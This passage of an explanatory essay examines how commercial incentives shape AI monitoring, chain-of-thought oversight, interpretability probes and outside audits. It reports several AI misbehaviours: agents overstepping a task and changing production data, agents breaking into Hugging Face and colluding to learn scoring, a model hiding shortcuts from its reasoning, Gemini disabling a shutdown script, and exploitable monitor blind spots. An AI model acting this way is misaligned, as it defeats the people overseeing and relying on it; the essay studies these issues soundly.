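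The ratings also varied widely. In one session, a person asked an agent to fix a bug and write some tests, but the agent also ran the whole production system, making hard-to-reverse changes to real data. Apollo's reference rating for the session was 8. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated it 2, partly because the bug fix was correct and nothing had crashed, and other models rated it between 5 and 7. If a customer had asked for alerts only at 7 or above, four of the seven models whose ratings Apollo lists would not have triggered an alert.

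Apollo sees it as an advantage that customers can choose this threshold, and for everyday failures it is. But a customer who is tired of alerts will raise it, and the choice will reflect the harm done by failures that the customer has already seen. Price also matters. Apollo recommends one model that costs 4 cents per session and a combination of three that costs 89 cents. A business with 10,000 sessions a day would pay $400 or $8,900 daily, and a manager who mostly worries about deleted files may not see the point of paying for the combination.

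A deeper problem is that an agent trying to cause damage can exploit the monitor's blind spots. Suppose there are 100 ways for an agent to damage a company's software, and a monitor misses ten of them. The monitor has a 90 percent chance of catching an agent that stumbles into one at random, but no chance of catching an agent that knows the ten and deliberately uses one. The same monitor could have an excellent record with customers and be useless against a capable agent that was working against them. Apollo found that Claude models' ratings were especially similar, which suggests shared blind spots. A Claude agent might then be able to predict fairly well what a Claude monitor would overlook. Apollo recommends combining models from different developers, which would help with accidents and probably with deception.

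Customers don't want an agent to claim it has finished work it hasn't done, which is already close to deception. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes a search of 8,600 real coding transcripts for overselling, such as hiding an error or calling an unfinished task complete, and for weakening a monitoring or review process without permission. A business has an interest in catching both, and a tool that catches them in ordinary use would be a reasonable starting point for catching a model that did them strategically.

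But the harder cases seem to need deliberate work. According to *A scalable monitoring research agenda* (2026), Apollo Research keeps a library of more than 40 types of failure for testing monitors. Some come from real incidents, while others, such as scheming (secretly pursuing goals that the developers or users didn't intend), come from theoretical concerns. *Training Deliberative Monitors for Black-Box Scheming Detection* reports that a fairly small model trained specifically to detect scheming did better than several general models that had only received instructions. That suggests specialised training is worth the effort, but a company that only responded to customers' complaints might never pay for it.

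Watcher can report a problem straight back to the agent so that the agent corrects itself. This saves the customer time and is useful for honest mistakes, but it also reveals to the agent what the monitor detects, which could make deception harder to catch. The effect is probably small within a single session, but it would be more serious if a developer used the same alerts to train its next model.

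### Reading a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, known as the chain of thought, before they answer. That text can be very useful to a monitor. If a coding agent writes that it can't fix the program and will change the test instead, a monitor can catch the trick without working it out from the code.

When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it hid the full chain of thought from users and gave several reasons. It wanted to be able to monitor the reasoning for signs of manipulation. For that, the reasoning has to be unconstrained, so OpenAI didn't want to train it to follow company policies or please users, and it didn't want to show users the unfiltered result. OpenAI also said it had considered user experience and competitive advantage. Competitors could use visible reasoning to train their own models, so hiding it protects OpenAI's business.

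The commercial and safety reasons for hiding a model's reasoning mostly support each other. If customers could read every line, the company would be under pressure to make the reasoning polite and reassuring, which would make it less informative. But customers and the independent monitors they buy can't see hidden reasoning, so those monitors have to rely on what the agent does and says in public. Anthropic chose a compromise for Claude 4 in 2025, as the software developer Simon Willison noted. A smaller model summarised the longest reasoning, about 5 percent of cases, and users could see the rest in full.

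*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, a post by Dragan and Popa (2026), describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts are ways to get a good score without doing the task properly, such as changing the test. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main results from Google's longer report. Words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less common in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent at the start of training to 36.4 percent by the end.

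These figures show how badly the reasoning could mislead a monitor. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, in line with the 26 percent rise. It would have mentioned about 89 of them at the start and 80 at the end. A monitor that read only the reasoning would report a 10 percent improvement while the problem got 26 percent worse, and the number of silent shortcuts would have risen from 11 to 46. (This is a rough calculation, because signs of a shortcut are not the same as a confirmed one.)

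Google also looked at a comparable run in which the penalty had no access to the reasoning, and the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This makes it fairly likely that the penalty caused the change. The evidence comes from a small training run outside any product, so the size of the effect could be quite different in a large model. Google cites the result as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

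A commercial developer could make the same mistake on purpose. Customers who read that an agent is planning to cheat will complain, and the quickest way to stop the complaints is to train the model not to write such things. That would damage a tool that could reveal much more dangerous plans. The damage would be hard to notice, unlike the gap in a filter that leaves out chemical weapons, because the monitor would keep running but find less.

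Models also differ in how well they can control what they write in their reasoning when asked to. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro does this better than any current model, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the relevant test didn't exist yet. A model with good control could more easily keep a plan out of its reasoning. That doesn't show that Gemini 3.1 Pro ever did so, and a commenter on the post thinks it may be an unusual model. But a developer can evidently release a model without knowing how far to trust its reasoning.

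### Agents that work inside the developer

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and found that many agents had communicated with each other although they were supposed to be isolated. Their main aim seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

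No customer had asked these agents to do anything, such as answer questions on ChatGPT or edit code, so a customer's monitor would not have seen them and checking the identity of API users would have been irrelevant. The company they broke into may not have bought anything from OpenAI, so it may have had no contract through which to demand better monitoring. Apollo Research argued in September that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

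Developers monitor the agents they use internally because, according to *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, they are concerned that a misaligned model could use its access to sabotage their work, including efforts to understand the risks of AI, which is not a commercial reason. The process is much the same as for misuse, with AI models flagging suspicious transcripts and people reviewing them, but the aim is to catch misbehavior by the company's own model.

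Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in Google's tests designed to tempt it, Dragan and Popa write, although in rare cases during training it did try to game its grading. The test result is reassuring, but it covers one model in one set of tests. METR has judged Anthropic's monitoring to be weaker than the public evidence suggested, so outsiders should be cautious about assuming that monitoring systems work well.

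A developer has some product reasons to watch its own agents. It uses them to write software, so it has as much to lose from a deleted database as PocketOS did. But a monitor bought for that purpose would check for broken code and missing files, and it might cover only the teams that build products. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were in an evaluation, where engineers expect hacking attempts and may not consider an attack a fault. After-the-fact review is also a weak defence against agents that can do serious damage before anyone reads the transcript. To prevent such damage, a developer would have to pay for real-time monitoring of experiments that earn no revenue, and accept that it will slow some of them down.

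## Has interpretability found commercial uses, and did they change the research?

A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning fails when the model stops writing down what it is doing, as in Google's accidental training run. Interpretability might avoid this problem by letting a monitor examine the model's internal computations instead.

### The safety aim and the sales pitch

Mechanistic interpretability, the most ambitious branch of the field, tries to reverse-engineer a model, much as a programmer might recover readable source code from a finished program. Researchers who set out this plan in 2021 hoped it would explain current safety problems and perhaps help anticipate those of powerful future models, according to a passage quoted in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026).

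Asking a model about its intentions may reveal something, but the answers aren't reliable. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei wanted a kind of brain scan that would directly show whether a model tends to deceive people or seek power, and how it is vulnerable to jailbreaks. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027.

Amodei's essay also makes a commercial case for interpretability. The law requires lenders to explain mortgage decisions, which prevents them from using models that nobody can explain. Other businesses avoid AI where a few mistakes could be very costly. Amodei said Anthropic would try to gain a unique advantage by selling interpretability to industries that need explanations, and advised any competitor who disliked this to invest in it too. This product justification is unusual because it was partly meant to get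 rivals to adopt the same safeguard.

Goodfire, a startup, has built its business on similar claims. Anthropic invested in its first large funding round, according to Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. Chowdhry's *Goodfire* (2026) reports that the startup raised another $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Goodfire's *Our Series B* describes a "model design environment" in which customers can study a model, change its behaviour and monitor it in use. The company says it halved the rate at which a language model made things up. In September 2026 Ai2, a research institute that develops open models, described how Goodfire had traced unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and tested ways to fix it.

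Large developers are interested too. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while staff were struggling to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches. The breaches were both a safety failure and a commercial embarrassment, so OpenAI's interest could be justified on safety or commercial grounds.

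### How a probe works

When a language model processes a token, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe turns these numbers into a score between 0 and 1:

score = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the list of activations and w is a list of weights, one for each activation. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, sums the results and adds a constant, b. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts the total into the score.

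Suppose a tiny model has three activations per token, and a probe for weapons questions has the weights (1, 2, −1) and b = −2. A question about nerve agents produces the activations (0.5, 2, 1). The weighted sum is 0.5 + 4 − 1 = 3.5, adding b gives 1.5, and the score is σ(1.5), or about 0.82. A question about baking bread produces the activations (1, 0.5, 2), so the weighted sum is 0 and the score is σ(−2), or about 0.12. If the company flags scores above 0.7, it flags only the question about nerve agents.

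Engineers find the weights by training the probe on many examples already labelled as harmful or harmless. Running the probe takes very little extra computation because the chatbot has to compute the activations anyway. *Constitutional Classifiers++* estimates that a probe on one mid-sized open model would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate small model would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

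### How a sparse autoencoder works

A probe can detect only what its labels describe, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels, so it might reveal something nobody thought to look for.

Models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. An SAE is meant to separate these concepts. Its encoder converts the activations into a much longer list of features, nearly all of which are zero for any given token. Its decoder then approximately rebuilds the original activations from the few nonzero features. Researchers train the SAE to rebuild the activations accurately while keeping few features active.

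The SAE might split the activations for a sentence about a famous bridge into five units of "bridge", three of "San Francisco", and zero of tens of thousands of other features. People, or another AI model, name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it and working out what it seems to represent.

Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet. It amplified one of them to make a version of the model that kept mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge. But Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, in which case 30 million would be at most 3 percent of them.

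### What companies have deployed

Companies mainly use these tools to screen text. The first stage of Anthropic's redesigned weapons filter is a probe, an idea that Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had earlier tested on questions about biological weapons in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. Google DeepMind uses probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*). Reflection AI, another developer, has built a probe for the same purpose (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026, *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*).

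Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* gives figures on the use of interpretability by a paying customer, the Japanese technology company Rakuten. Rakuten uses probes to find names, addresses and other personal details in messages to its AI agents so it can filter them out.

| | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic, biological weapons** | About the same as a separate classifier 2% of the chatbot's size | Roughly 0.1% of the chatbot's computation, compared with 2% |
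| **Google DeepMind, cyberattacks** | 2.64% weighted error, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | More than 10,000 times cheaper |
| **Reflection AI, cyberattacks** | Caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a model reading the text | Output slowed by 0.6%, using one extra processor |
| **Rakuten, personal details** | Scored 96%, compared with 51% when the same small model answered in words | 10 to 500 times cheaper than larger models of similar accuracy |

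The savings are large in every case, but the accuracy varies. Reflection AI's probe caught many more harmful passages than the model reading the text, but an AI model labelled all the probe's training data, and the researchers used the same kind of procedure to label the test passages. Some of the probe's lead may therefore come from having learned that model's labelling patterns. The researchers also allowed the probe to flag up to 5 percent of a set of difficult harmless conversations, a rate far too high for ordinary customers.

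A product can influence how researchers measure success. Google DeepMind's weighted error, for example, counts blocking an ordinary request ten times as heavily as missing an attack. This is sensible for a service whose users are almost all harmless, but it can make a weaker defence look nearly as good as a stronger one. When the researchers had an AI model disguise attacks as stories, the probe they selected missed 42 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21 percent, yet their overall errors were only 0.6 percentage points apart. Kramár and colleagues published the separate figures, but a manager who looked only at the overall score wouldn't notice the gap in missed attacks.

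They got the lowest error by having the probe handle the clear cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash decide the uncertain 8 percent, although the margins of error are wide. Anthropic also combines its probe with a classifier that reads the text. The two make somewhat different mistakes, so together they catch more than either alone.

Simple probes can also miss a request hidden in a long document. Suppose a document has 10,000 tokens, and before σ converts the scores, ten neighbouring tokens score 6 and the rest score −4. The average is −3.99, so a probe that averages over the whole document doesn't flag it. Google DeepMind's averaging probe missed 99 percent of the attacks that researchers placed inside very long inputs. The selected probe missed 3 percent. It uses the highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens, which would be 6 in this example.

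It is also unclear how well probes withstand direct attacks. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* argues that they are harder to fool, because manipulating a model's internal activations is harder than manipulating its answers. Cunningham and colleagues had warned that probes might be easier to attack, partly because they are built into the model under attack. Paid attackers later found only one serious flaw in Anthropic's combined system, but that doesn't show how well the probe would do alone.

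The announcement says Anthropic's system spent a month in "deployment" on customer traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* calls it a shadow deployment, which normally means the system runs without affecting what users receive. The evidence of actual use is therefore clearer for Google DeepMind.

### Did Rakuten need interpretability?

Goodfire says Rakuten's system is the first known business use of SAEs to screen text for a language model. Goodfire trained it entirely on invented messages to avoid using customers' personal details. A probe that used SAE features performed better on real messages than an ordinary probe.

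But Goodfire also tested a conventional classifier, based on a much smaller model it had trained for the task. The classifier found just as many personal details when only exact matches counted, and more when partial matches counted too. Goodfire accepts that a conventional classifier is sometimes the better choice, but argues that a company can add new probes cheaply without retraining the whole system, and can inspect the features to check that a probe isn't relying on an accidental pattern.

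These are reasonable advantages, but they fall far short of reading a model's hidden goals. Rakuten's probes are designed to detect personal details in what users write, and those at Anthropic and Google DeepMind are designed to detect users who want to do harm. Detecting such users can help prevent catastrophic misuse. The original aim was to find out what the model itself is trying to do. It is harder to build a probe for that because nobody has a labelled collection of real hidden goals. Researchers can train models to have artificial ones, but a probe that detects those may miss a goal that develops on its own.

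Anthropic says its probes build on its interpretability research, but linear probes have existed since 2016. They also produce a score without an explanation, and a lender couldn't justify refusing a mortgage with a score of 0.82. None of these deployments provides the explanations that Amodei hoped to sell to regulated industries.

### Why Google DeepMind turned away from SAEs

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). It then tested them on a task other people cared about, recognising harmful requests, including ones disguised with unfamiliar jailbreaks. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the results in March 2025.

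The team expected SAEs to do well, because a probe that used a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns. But ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. A probe using one SAE feature couldn't learn the training examples. With about 20 features it learned them but did noticeably worse on the new jailbreaks, and training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The SAE seemed to discard some of the information the task required.

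The team stopped giving priority to basic research on SAEs, citing other disappointing results as well. One of these studies, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), found that simpler methods could match SAEs even at jobs that had first looked promising, such as spotting poor-quality data. Later, in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data whose true features they knew, and their SAEs recovered only 9 percent of those features. This result doesn't depend on any practical task, and it shows that SAEs were also failing at what they were designed to do.

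In December 2025 the team set out a broader change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), giving up the goal of almost completely reverse-engineering models. They recommended choosing a real safety goal, such as catching a model that is scheming, and then a "proxy task" on today's models that would show progress towards it. They also advised researchers to try the simplest method first and check after about two weeks whether an approach is working.

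The main reason was that the team had found it easy to fool itself. It had improved its SAEs by measuring how accurately they rebuilt activations, but nobody knew what level of accuracy would make them useful. It also expected powerful AI fairly soon, which left less time for methods that might take decades. Simple methods also kept working. For example, when Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, the researchers read its written reasoning and traced the behavior to confusion between two conflicting instructions. Once they added an instruction that shutting down took priority, it always complied.

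Nanda and colleagues' best example is from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved in the company's existing alignment tests, partly because it had become good at recognising tests. Researchers found a pattern in its activations associated with recognising tests and subtracted it while the model ran. Its misbehaviour rate then rose from zero to about 8 percent. Subtracting the pattern may itself have caused some of the misbehaviour. Nanda and colleagues doubt this but think researchers should check. SAEs did no better than this simpler technique.

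That work is directly relevant to whether a developer can trust its own safety tests, though no customer had asked for it. It is the best evidence in this section that research can be practical without being commercial.

### Did Google's business needs cause the change?

Nanda and colleagues deny that they had to prove themselves useful to Google, and say they have a lot of freedom to pursue long-term impact. They distinguish proxy tasks from applied interpretability, whose goal is a present use such as monitoring for misuse. They also point out that several researchers outside AI companies had argued for a similar approach.

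Five of the eight people who wrote the post also worked on the Gemini probes, which Google DeepMind described in a paper the following month. This overlap is equally consistent with the team following the company's needs and with the team discovering in 2025 how good linear probes were, then finding a use for them. In either case, the poor results for SAEs would have been a good reason to change course, so commercial pressure isn't needed to explain the change.

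### The case for full explanations

Some researchers think the practical approach would make the field abandon projects too early. One commenter on the post asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin, before developing their theories, trying to predict how those theories would change the world and considering only plans that would produce results within ten years. Important discoveries often come from curiosity, so dropping every project without quick results could eliminate the best ones. Nanda and colleagues accept that this might be true. They disagree among themselves about how much curiosity-driven work the field needs, but think it already has more than enough because researchers enjoy doing it.

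*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* makes the narrower criticism that researchers judge interpretability methods against methods that take less work because they only look at a model's behaviour. Projects survive if they beat these simpler methods, whether or not they helped anyone understand the model. Over time, researchers can come to pursue better task scores instead of understanding.

Some researchers have also become more optimistic about full explanations. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argued in a long post that neurons may be much easier to understand than people had thought. In an old image-recognition model, for example, one neuron responded to both cars and cats, which seemed unrelated. Cammarata now thinks it was detecting a V shape they share. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports enthusiasm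 from some researchers and doubts from others. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the argument little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 percent of a leading model's workings.

Goodfire has since published evidence suggesting that relatively few of a language model's neurons matter at any moment. Removing the weakest 92 percent of neuron activations in some models increased their prediction error by only 2.9 percent. As testingthewaters points out, nobody outside the leading developers knows whether this applies to their models, whose designs are secret. Nanda remains pessimistic about the most ambitious vision for interpretability, which he told the interviewer Wiblin is probably dead.

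Goodfire, a company with customers, is now doing some of the most ambitious interpretability research, while a team inside Google has moved away from such work. Goodfire has a commercial reason to be optimistic, since its product is worth more if models are easy to understand. But its research is still evidence against the idea that commercial funding always pushes researchers towards modest goals.

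### Is present usefulness a good test?

Whether a probe or a sparse autoencoder (SAE) works better depends heavily on the task. A probe should do well at recognising harmful requests, because that task has thousands of labelled examples. Nobody has labelled examples of a hidden goal, so an SAE could be the better tool for finding one even if it is worse at recognising harmful requests. Nanda and colleagues agree that SAEs are useful for discovering unexpected things inside a model.

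A fairer test is a game in which one group trains a model to have a hidden goal and another group, which doesn't know the goal, tries to find it. SAEs have helped the second group find the goal. But that group also had a set of training documents, a few of which were obviously suspicious, so some of the solutions were essentially clever document searches. That probably wouldn't work on a goal that no document describes.

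Any such test can mislead. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that only detects thoughts like "I should lie now". It could get a perfect score on a test full of such thoughts and still fail against a model that deceives people more subtly. They recommend changing the task when it no longer tracks the real goal. A safety team can do that, but a business that sells a detector for personal details has no reason to, because finding personal details is its real goal.

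Still, research without a practical test did worse in this case. The Google DeepMind team worked on SAEs for months and improved the SAEs' scores, but learned little about whether SAEs would help with safety. So the turn to practical tasks seems justified, if researchers choose tasks that resemble the dangers they worry about. Most of the published figures come from commercial tasks that don't much resemble hidden goals.

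### Does understanding models make them more powerful?

A developer who knows why a model fails can also make it more capable, and Goodfire advertises this. A model that makes up half as many facts is a better product, and Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, wants to "design intelligence rather than stumbling into it". If he succeeds, interpretability could speed up the development of the systems it was meant to make safe.

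A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that curiosity about deep truths drove much of the progress in AI until recently, so encouraging more of it could do harm, even among safety researchers. Another commenter replies that early AI researchers did try to understand how thinking works, but that deep learning took off when the field set this aside and pursued measurable results. By this account, understanding has contributed little to the recent growth in capabilities, though the second commenter concedes that it is easy to make a theory fit the past.

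The reply is fairly convincing about the past, but Goodfire's whole business aims to make the future different. The objection is also stronger for some tools than for others. A probe that blocks questions about biological weapons doesn't make a model more capable, but a method for reducing invented facts does. Customers have more reason to pay for the second, so justifying interpretability by its use in products will tend to favour the kind that the objection is about. Amodei would answer that AI is advancing quickly anyway, and that every improvement in interpretability makes people more likely to find a model's problems in time.

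Using interpretability to train models carries a further risk. A model rewarded for scoring low on a probe might learn to produce activations that lower the score without behaving any better, much as the model in Google's accidental run learned not to mention its shortcuts. A company could reduce this risk by using some probes only for tests, but it would then give up any product improvement that training with them might have brought.

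## Who asks for audits of AI developers, and what do the audits cover?

Most of what the public knows about Anthropic's filters, Google's probes and the monitoring at either company comes from the companies themselves. An audit lets an outsider check, but people ask for audits for different reasons. A bank wants to know that its customers' records are safe with a supplier, while a researcher who fears a catastrophe wants to know whether the supplier's next model might sabotage the supplier itself. An audit can thoroughly check the security of the bank's records without examining the risk of sabotage.

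### What corporate buyers ask for

Business customers commonly ask a software supplier for a SOC 2 report, which follows criteria written by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. An accounting firm examines how the supplier protects its systems. The report must cover security, and the supplier can add privacy, confidentiality, availability and processing accuracy. In the more demanding version, the accountants check whether the protections worked over several months. They read policies, inspect settings and take samples. For example, they might pick 25 people who left the company and check how quickly it closed their accounts.

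The supplier chooses the accountants, pays them and describes the system they will examine. The report normally goes to customers under a confidentiality agreement, so the public doesn't see it.

ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard specific to AI, requires a company to have a sound system for managing AI, including a policy, people responsible for the system, and a process for assessing risks to individuals and society. An accredited firm interviews staff and reads records, then issues a certificate that normally lasts three years, with yearly checks. The company pays for the audit and can advertise the certificate, but it rarely publishes the auditor's full findings. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified.

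The standard sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be. Each company chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk, and the auditor checks that the company follows its own process. Two developers could therefore hold the same certificate even if only one has a filter for weapons questions.

Justifying audits by their benefits to today's products is a very effective way to get companies to pay for them. Large customers often refuse to sign without a SOC 2 report, so a small startup may buy one before it hires a lawyer. The audits also reduce catastrophic risk somewhat, because the controls that protect a bank's records can also make a model's weights harder to steal.

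### What insurers ask for

Insurers have a stronger reason than most customers to look closely, because they pay when something goes wrong. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup, wrote the AIUC-1 standard for businesses that want to certify and insure their AI agents. Two of its founders worked at Anthropic and METR, and they chose this commercial route partly because they worry about much more powerful AI. Kvist, Dattani and Wang argue in *Underwriting Superintelligence* (2025) that insurers can make safety financially worthwhile by setting standards and checking that clients meet them, as fire insurers have done since Benjamin Franklin's time.

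The AIUC-1 standard includes technical tests of an AI agent for problems such as leaked data, jailbreaks and invented answers. The business that wants the certificate pays for the audit and can show the results to its customers. Unlike SOC 2, AIUC-1 mentions catastrophic misuse, and it calls for businesses to implement or document protections that keep the agent from helping with weapons and cyberattacks.

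Most agents run on another company's model, so a business can presumably meet the requirement to "document" a filter by describing the one that Anthropic or OpenAI already runs. In that case, the certificate adds no new check on the filter itself.

An insurer also has no financial interest in the part of a catastrophe's damage that exceeds the policy limit. In an invented example, a policy pays at most $50 million. A catastrophe with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 then costs the insurer $5,000 a year on average, whether it would kill a hundred people or a million. A $2 million chatbot error with a yearly chance of 1 in 20 costs it $100,000 a year on average, so the insurer would sensibly spend most of its auditing budget on the chatbot error.

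| Catastrophic risk | SOC 2 | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Someone steals a model's weights** | Partly, if the company includes the relevant systems | Partly, through risk management | Partly, through security controls |
| **A user gets help with a biological weapon** | Not examined | Only whether the company has a process for such risks | Whether protections exist or the business can describe them |
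| **A model secretly works against its developer** | Not examined | Only the process | Not examined inside the developer |
| **AI speeds up AI research faster than safeguards can keep up** | Not examined | Only the process | Not examined |

The last two risks can arise at a developer long before it sells the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the example of a misaligned model that tries to poison its successor. No one has bought the model at that stage, so no customer can ask for a certificate.

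### New York City's hiring law

Regulators can demand audits that customers don't ask for, but a law can leave companies a lot of discretion. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks job applicants. An employer that uses such software must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, post a summary of the results and notify applicants.

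The auditor calculates what share of each group the software selects, then divides each share by the highest one. If the software selects 60 of 200 men and 36 of 150 women, the rates are 30 and 24 percent, and the women's ratio is 0.8. American employment regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. But the city's law sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the software. The auditor needs only data about applicants and selections, and doesn't have to understand how the software works.

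In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. The students found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants, so fewer than 1 employer in 20 had posted an audit.

The law allowed this because it covers software only if it substantially assists or replaces a person's judgement. Under the city's rules, that means the employer considers only the software's score, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a person. Each employer decides whether its own software meets this definition and doesn't have to disclose its decision. A missing audit may therefore mean that an employer is breaking the law, that it has no such software, or that it thinks its recruiters make the final decision. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell which explanation is true. Employers also had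 a reason to read the law narrowly, since publishing a bad ratio could help a rejected applicant sue.

The city did little to find out more. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

Bias in hiring is a present concern with identifiable victims, and the auditor's calculation takes a few minutes once the data is ready, yet most employers published nothing. This suggests that a present-day concern may not be enough to produce audits, although much of the trouble came from one badly drafted definition, which depended on how much a recruiter relies on a score. Legislators can define a large AI developer by its revenue and the computation it uses, which are harder to dispute.

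### METR's review of Anthropic

The audits that come closest to examining catastrophic risk have mostly been voluntary. In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page Risk Report that concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that the previous rating was "very low".

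Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives several reasons for that conclusion. Its models probably can't do much in secret. They are very unlikely to have a severe misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere without anyone having noticed. And if a model did misbehave in some situations, monitoring and other barriers would probably prevent a catastrophe.

METR's reviewers agreed with the rating as their best guess, mainly because they thought the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*).

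This difference matters because capabilities are growing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 1 percent chance of being capable of causing a catastrophe, a 10 percent chance of being misaligned enough to try, and a 50 percent chance of getting past the safeguards if it does. Multiplying these gives a risk of 0.05 percent. If the next model has a 50 percent chance of being capable and nothing else changes, the risk is 2.5 percent, or 50 times as high. If a company's low risk rating came from good safeguards instead, the next model would raise its risk much less.

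The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one, so their agreement offers little reassurance about later models.

Anthropic gave METR a fuller version of the report than it published. Examples that appeared only in the fuller version led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring, a safeguard the argument partly depended on, was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The withheld material may have included details that would help an attacker, which is a good reason for secrecy, but the public needed an outside reviewer to learn that the published report made the monitoring look too strong.

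Jurkovic and colleagues also describe the review as "relatively lightweight", and they based it only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. It asked for minor changes, and METR says none of them altered a conclusion.

METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict when it reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risk of AI automating research. It agreed that the risk was very low but thought the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a no. METR accepted the conclusion mostly because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

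A company can easily quote such a review as an endorsement. But the reviews also had some practical effect, since METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version of the February report after receiving its comments.

Developers can discover incidents they had missed while preparing for an outside check that no buyer's certificate would require. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, and found three. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that, while assembling material for METR, staff found a set of transcripts the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

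### When the most important evidence is a trade secret

METR had much better access for its next assessment, which covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), however, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

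This secrecy, like the protection of model weights, serves both safety and business. Publishing the methods behind faster AI development could raise the risk at every other developer, but those methods are also among the most valuable things Anthropic owns.

The two reviews show that a company's formal rights are a poor guide to what the public learns. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review but left it intact. METR could freely share the high-level conclusions of its November assessment, but the published version lacked most of the best evidence. The difference is probably due largely to subject matter, since misalignment is embarrassing to a company but research methods are commercially valuable. METR could still say that redactions had occurred and describe the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss.

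METR could still disagree in public. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic stated in its amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The company attributed this to what it expected from future models, not to what it had observed in current ones, so the timing alone doesn't show that METR's review prompted the statement.

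Those November documents came out almost twelve weeks after the report they assessed. A delay that long is a problem if the purpose is to stop a dangerous model in time, though a customer choosing between suppliers might not mind it.

### Assessors inside the companies

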